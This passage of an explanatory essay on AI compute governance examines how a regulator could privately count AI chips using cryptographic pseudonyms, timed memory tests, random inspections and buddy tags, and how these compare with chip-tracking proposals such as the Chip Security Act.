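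Bernstein reported at the meeting that 100 coefficients add about 3 kilobytes to a proof and take less than a second to process, while 1,000 add about 32 kilobytes. That is about 32 bytes per coefficient. For one regulator over five years, the requirements would be:

| Epoch | Coefficients needed | Added to each proof |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20 | 0.6 kB |
| One month | 60 | 1.9 kB |
| One day | 1,826 | 58 kB |
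| One hour | 43,824 | 1.4 MB |

A second regulator with its own monthly count would raise the monthly figure to 120, and joint counts would add more. An operator worried about quantum computers would have to either leave the pseudonym out of its hourly reports or send reports less often.

Participants at the W3C meeting thought a person's digital wallet should record how many contexts it has used and refuse to go over the limit. For chips, the operator's host could do the same. Otherwise, a regulator could use up the coefficients by inventing basenames. A chip that reaches its limit needs new coefficients from the issuer. These must take effect at the start of a new epoch so that the regulator doesn't count the chip twice.

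The group also discussed computing each pseudonym as an ordinary hash of the secret and the context. As far as anyone knows, quantum computers can't undo a good hash, so a chip could use any number of basenames. But someone might later find a weakness in the hash, and the zero-knowledge proofs this would require had no finished standards. Three weeks later, the group chose the polynomial to avoid delaying BBS, and planned to leave room for other kinds of pseudonym. By default, a holder would still have only one secret. A regulator that plans to keep its lists should therefore require more than one secret per chip from the start, and the issuer should give every chip the same number of secrets, since verifiers can see that number.

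### Post-quantum attestation in 2026

The polynomial protects old records but doesn't stop a quantum computer from forging new BBS credentials. To prevent such forgery, chips would need a DAA scheme built on problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve quickly.

Several such schemes exist on paper. *A Framework for Efficient Lattice based DAA*, by Chen, El Kassem and colleagues, uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and its signatures are about 2 megabytes each. *Hash-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation* (2023) proposed the first post-quantum version that relies only on tools such as hash functions. The most practical design so far may be the one in *Collaborative, Segregated NIZK (CoSNIZK) and More Efficient Lattice-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation*, by Chen, Hough and El Kassem, which also uses lattices but reduces the signature to 38 kilobytes.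 At that size, signatures from 600 chips would take about 23 megabytes, and signatures from 100,000 chips about 3.8 gigabytes. This is nearly 60 times as much as the signatures in the Scrappy tests would take, but still manageable for a quarterly count.

Hardware standards are moving in another direction. In March 2026, the Trusted Computing Group announced a new TPM specification that supports two post-quantum algorithms, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. TPMs can use ML-DSA for attestation, but it is an ordinary signature scheme, so anyone who checks a signature can recognise the key that made it. The group's guidance for buyers, *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?*, focuses on the same two algorithms. Even the older elliptic-curve DAA has been an optional package in the group's security profile for PC TPMs since 2021, according to the change history in *Protection Profile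 PC Client Specific TPM* (2025).

A manufacturer that followed these standards could soon offer chips with quantum-safe device keys, which give an exact count and a permanent trail. For a private count, it could either build in a scheme that is still at the research stage or start with BBS pseudonyms and switch later. If it started with BBS, it would need enough coefficients to protect the stored lists, and it would have to replace the credentials before quantum computers can forge them. That is possible only if the chips' firmware can be updated to use the new scheme after the chips are in service.

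## Which rules about chip numbers the count can check

All the methods described so far count only chips that answer. If an operator switches a chip off, unplugs it or keeps it in a building that nobody knows about, the list of pseudonyms looks the same as if the chip didn't exist. If the list has d different pseudonyms, each with a valid proof, and no chip holds two credentials, then at least d chips answered. The operator may own any number of others that didn't answer, so d is a lower bound on the size of its fleet, which is enough to check some rules but not others.

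### Floors, ceilings and full accounts

A floor requires an operator to have at least a certain number of chips. The operator in the running example claims 1,000 compliant chips but produces only 600 pseudonyms, so its claim is unsupported. The count doesn't disprove the claim, because the other 400 chips might be in repair or behind a broken network switch. But an operator with 1,000 chips wants all of them to respond, so the regulator can allow several attempts and then ask the operator to explain any chips still missing.

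A rule setting a minimum number of AI chips for a company matters mainly because missing chips may have gone to somebody else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips able to verify their location would give owners a cheap way to show they still have them. A count of pseudonyms can show that an owner still has enough chips, but not that they are the same chips. An operator with 1,000 chips could sell 400 imported ones to a smuggler, buy 400 others at home and still produce 1,000 pseudonyms. The issuer could make this harder by signing an export batch number into each credential, just as it could sign the chip's model. The regulator could then count the chips from a batch without learning which was which, as long as the batch was large.

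An operator can hide a breach of a ceiling by stopping some chips from answering. If a rule allows at most 600 chips and the operator has 1,000, it can let 600 answer and stop the other 400 from answering. The regulator then receives exactly what an honest operator with 600 chips would send, and sending more challenges doesn't help. The count can prove a breach only if a 601st chip answers, which a careful cheat will prevent.

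Issuing only 600 credentials would not enforce the ceiling either, because today's chips can train models without one. Limiting credentials might work if chips needed regular permission to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a licensing scheme in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. A regulator could grant one licence per pseudonym and stop at 600, so that silent chips soon became almost useless. Ansari judges that such hardware still needs research and development, and expects many states to reject a scheme that lets one authority disable their chips.

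A full account requires every chip sold either to respond or to have a known reason for not responding, such as storage or destruction. If a manufacturer sold 1,000 chips and 600 respond, 400 are unaccounted for. The regulator can do this subtraction only if it has a total that the operator cannot alter, taken from production records, sales records or the issuer's register. It also has to deduct retired chips. To confirm a retirement, an inspector could watch the chip give one last pseudonym under a basename reserved for retirements, and then watch it being destroyed.

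Full accounts are difficult to achieve across the whole industry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If 2% of them failed to answer for innocent reasons, 80,000 would be unaccounted for. The paper treats a cluster as large-scale once it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, so many such clusters could be hidden among the 80,000. Reducing the number unaccounted for to 4,000 would require 99.9% of the GPUs to answer. Chips sold before the scheme began would also have no credentials until someone enrolled them. A full account is therefore more realistic for one operator or one export batch than for the world.

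### What the main proposals need from a count

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checks on a state or company's declared uses of computing power and checks for undeclared ones. Undeclared work could take place in known or hidden data centres, and a cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest.

In the scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues, owners declare their large clusters, possibly through a registry of chips. Declaring individual chips makes verification easier, but Baker and colleagues consider it "not strictly necessary". An owner could therefore declare a number of chips and use its chips to confirm that number under pseudonyms. This would establish a minimum but wouldn't rule out hidden clusters. To detect those, Baker and colleagues propose checking the locations and owners of a random sample of chips, from the factory to their destruction. Pseudonyms that expire every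 quarter can't support such a check, so the sampled chips, but not the others, would have to reveal a permanent identity.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a flexHEG, which encloses an AI chip and a second processor in a tamper-proof case. The second processor can observe everything that enters or leaves the chip, and it signs receipts for the chip's work. Other devices can combine receipts to hide details. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z operations to a model, the combined receipt might show only that the total was below some limit.

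An owner could also use receipts to show that it had not secretly trained a large model. The receipts would have to add up to the full capacity of its data centres, including idle time, and that capacity depends on the number of chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 600 chips can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, so an owner that admits to having only 600 can present receipts for exactly that amount. Its 400 silent chips could meanwhile perform just over 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in the treaty proposal mentioned earlier. A count of pseudonyms can't rule this out, because it provides a lower bound on the number of chips and the accounting requires an upper bound.

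Petrie and colleagues also suggest that an operator might want to prove that all the devices it bought for a data centre are connected to one another, to show that none has gone elsewhere. The processors inside the cases could perhaps exchange identities and report only the total. That would make pseudonyms unnecessary, but everyone would have to trust the cases and their software. The original idea for flexHEGs went further, because no authority would need to know who owned a device or where it was. But Petrie and colleagues think early versions will need occasional physical inspections, which require a registry of owners and locations.

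Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how soon they could work, and puts a registry that follows each chip from factory to destruction in the near-term group. Ansari compares this registry to the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material. Fewer than two dozen plants could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, which makes it easier to establish the total number of chips. A private count could use that total without adopting the rest of the registry.

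Another, more detailed proposal is for a public register of chip owners, run by an international non-profit body. It would record when each chip was made, sold, rented out or destroyed. The buyer would have to confirm every sale, because a seller cannot easily prove that it no longer has a chip. Manufacturers would pay a deposit of, say, 5% of a chip's price, and later owners would get it back in instalments over five years if their entries were in order.

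Deposits could also work with pseudonyms, if the regulator repaid them in instalments for each chip that answered. If the deposit were 5% of the $30,000 price that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, an operator that kept 400 chips silent for five years would lose $600,000. The chips would have cost $12 million, so the deposit might persuade careless owners to respond but would hardly deter a determined cheat.

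### Tracking the chips first

None of these proposals specifies pseudonymous counting, and each relies at some point on knowing how many chips exist or where they are. Critics have raised this dependence as an objection to verification more generally. One recent design would monitor data centres through taps on their network cables, so that rival states would not need mutually trusted chips. A critic replied that the states would still need a chip-tracking system they both trust. Inspectors would not know to tap a data centre that a government and its companies had built in secret.

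The designer agreed, and replied that hidden data centres are a very important problem that has to be solved before the taps are useful. The designer added that the design does not address it and that the solutions are probably more political than technical.

The objection applies equally to a private count, and the strength of the reply depends on who makes the chips. If a state buys all its chips abroad, the sellers' records give a total that the state can't change, although smuggled chips may be missing from it. If the state has its own factories, it can leave some of their output unrecorded, and no cryptography will reveal those chips. To find them, other states would need access to the factories or good intelligence about them.

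### What US legislators are considering

The Chip Security Act, the most prominent bill on the subject in 2026, does not appear to call for pseudonymous counting either. It was introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a news item from Senator Banks's office (2026), reported that the Act might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill. In November it was still under negotiation, and the final text of the defence bill was due in December.

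*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill lets the Commerce Department choose from about four security mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" and having chips answer signals that reveal their approximate location.

An inventory could in principle be a count of pseudonyms. But the bill is about whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination, so a total alone would not be enough. The regulator would have to learn at least each chip's export batch, and would still need evidence of where the chips were.

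### Timed work

As described earlier, a regulator can also test hardware without relying on keys by giving every claimed chip a heavy task at the same instant. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) measured GPUs' responses to such tasks to detect whether a GPU was busy with other work. It did not try to count GPUs.

The experiments covered four kinds of task. Two ran on a T4, a small older GPU: a hash puzzle that needs a lot of memory, and a long chain of calculations in which each step depends on the last. A third multiplied matrices with 32,768 rows and columns on an H100. These three tasks all took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU. The times for the hash and matrix puzzles also varied a great deal by chance, so a regulator would need results from many puzzles to reach a conclusion.

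The fourth task looks the most useful for counting. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment, they asked for a hash that depended on data scattered throughout the block. When the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's, the hash took over 350 milliseconds longer.

To adapt this to a count, a regulator could give each of the 1,000 claimed GPUs its own block of 60 gigabytes and challenge all of them at once. The blocks would take up 60 terabytes. The operator's 600 H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, hold only 48 terabytes, enough for 800 blocks even if the operator packs them perfectly. At least 200 answers should therefore be late. With blocks of 48 gigabytes, all 1,000 would fit and the operator might pass. A newer GPU with 192 gigabytes could hold three 60-gigabyte blocks, so the regulator would also need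 to know which GPU models the operator has.

Such a test would be disruptive. Delivering the blocks would take 80 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, and three-quarters of each H100's memory would be unavailable for other work until the test ended. Its accuracy is also uncertain. Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold for a late answer or measure how often the test would give a wrong result. They could recognise a GPU's model from tiny rounding errors in its calculations, but they could not tell two GPUs of the same model apart, and their test allows one to do the other's work. In a count, companies could therefore lend each other GPUs.

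Timed work also gives only a lower bound, since silent chips need not take part. It is useful because it fails in different ways from a count of pseudonyms. An operator that has copied secrets from chips it sold, or obtained false credentials from a dishonest issuer, can produce as many valid pseudonyms as it likes, but it still can't fit 60 terabytes of data into 48 terabytes of memory.

### Inspecting a random sample

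Ansari classes physical inspection as possible today but labour-intensive. Random sampling reduces the labour. Suppose the operator declares a position in a server rack for each of its 1,000 claimed chips, and inspectors choose positions at random. If 400 are empty, six checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Smaller shortfalls take more work:

| Chips missing from 1,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
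|---|---|
| 400 | 6 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 1 | 950 |

The sample needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips hardly grows with the size of the fleet. About 300 checks will probably reveal a 1% shortfall whether the operator claims 100,000 chips or 10 million.

Inspectors could also use sampling to look for silent chips. This combination seems to be new, but it needs only the pseudonyms already described:

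1. A week before the quarter ends, the regulator closes its list, which contains 600 pseudonyms.
2. Inspectors arrive unannounced and choose 50 chips at random from those they find in the racks.
3. They disconnect each chip's server from the network and ask the chip, over a cable, for its pseudonym under the same basename.
4. They check whether that pseudonym is on the list.

If the building contains 1,000 chips, about 20 of the 50 will be missing from the list. The inspectors can also estimate the total from the sample. If 30 of the 50 are on the list, the 600 listed chips make up about three-fifths of the fleet, which suggests a total of 1,000. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and counting the marked ones in the next catch.

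Disconnecting the server prevents a silent chip from forwarding the request to a chip on the list. The inspectors also have to treat a chip that can't respond as unexplained until the operator shows that it is broken. The loss of privacy is small, because the regulator learns where 50 pseudonyms belong and those pseudonyms expire a week later.

Either kind of inspection must be a surprise. Rehman criticises the word "periodic" in the Chip Security Act because a company that knows the date can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Four hundred GPUs fit into 50 servers, which a few lorries could take away overnight. Inspectors can sample only the buildings they enter. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a data centre's design during construction to rule out hidden rooms, but they expect inspectors to have trouble finding clusters that are underwater, well disguised or spread over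 many small sites.

### Buddy tags

Arms controllers have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. A treaty might limit the number of missiles, but states don't like inspectors attaching devices to them or recording which is which. Around the end of the Cold War, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States worked on an alternative, the "buddy tag".

Under a limit of 600 missiles, a state would receive 600 tags that are very hard to copy. Each tag stays near a missile without touching it. Inspectors announce a site at short notice, and the state may not move anything there after that. A motion sensor inside each tag shows whether anyone has moved it since the announcement, which prevents the state from rushing in spare tags from another site. The inspectors then count the missiles and the tags. If they find 20 missiles and 19 tags, the state has broken the rules. They don't need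 to identify any missile, and they don't have to visit every site, because an extra missile could be discovered anywhere.

A regulator could try to use credentials as tags by issuing 600 and treating any chip without one as a violation, as the inspection for silent chips does. But a buddy tag is a separate object that inspectors can build and examine themselves, while a credential depends on the security of the chip it is meant to authenticate. If an operator extracts a secret and copies it into a second chip, both chips will pass at different sites. A pseudonym also has no equivalent of the buddy tag's motion sensor and doesn't show where a chip is, so inspectors have to disconnect the server first.

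Physical tags beside the servers would avoid these problems, but a large operator would need thousands of them. The hardest difference to overcome is that chips are easier to hide than missiles. Missiles are large, relatively few and usually kept at military bases, so inspectors have some idea where to look. A few hundred chips can run in an ordinary building with a good electricity supply, and their owner can use them from another continent.

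### The case for identifying every chip

Private counting leaves so much to inspectors and sales records that a regulator might reasonably prefer to identify every chip. The best argument for doing so is that it would help investigators trace smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A perfect full account would have revealed that number but not who was responsible. With a list of device keys, investigators could see which chips were missing, look up which companies first bought them and question those companies.

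Identification is also simpler. Today's GPUs already have device keys, whereas a private count needs new firmware and an issuer. A regulator with device keys can tell a repaired chip from a new one and notice if an operator has replaced 50 chips since the last quarter. The information may not be very sensitive either. Baker and colleagues argue that a list of who owns which chips is much less valuable to a rival than the models running on them, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

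Tracking chips by location may also be feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association has publicly called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

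The main argument against identification is that a government could use the records for other purposes. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use hardware mechanisms for surveillance unless rules restrict who sees the information and how they may act on it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use ownership records to choose military targets, though they think deterrence and physical protection would reduce the danger.

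Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out any reading that requires a kill switch or other mechanism that impairs a chip. That answers the fear that Washington could turn chips off, but not the worry that a foreign government would keep a permanent record of where they are.

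Inspectors need to know which sites have chips and roughly how many, but they don't need each chip's history. For export controls, the regulator wants that history, so identifying chips is the better choice. For a numerical limit between rival states, the history is of little use, and requiring it might be enough to prevent an agreement.

A regulator can also use the two methods in sequence. Baker and colleagues recommend that a verifier with ambiguous evidence first ask for clarification, then investigate, and only then demand more intrusive checks. A regulator could routinely count pseudonyms and ask for device keys only from an operator whose count fell short. In the running example, 600 chips would identify themselves, and the manufacturer's sales records would show which 400 were missing. An operator whose chips all answered would never have to identify them. The regulator could not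 easily invent a shortfall as an excuse to ask for keys, because the operator could show a court its own copies of the answers.
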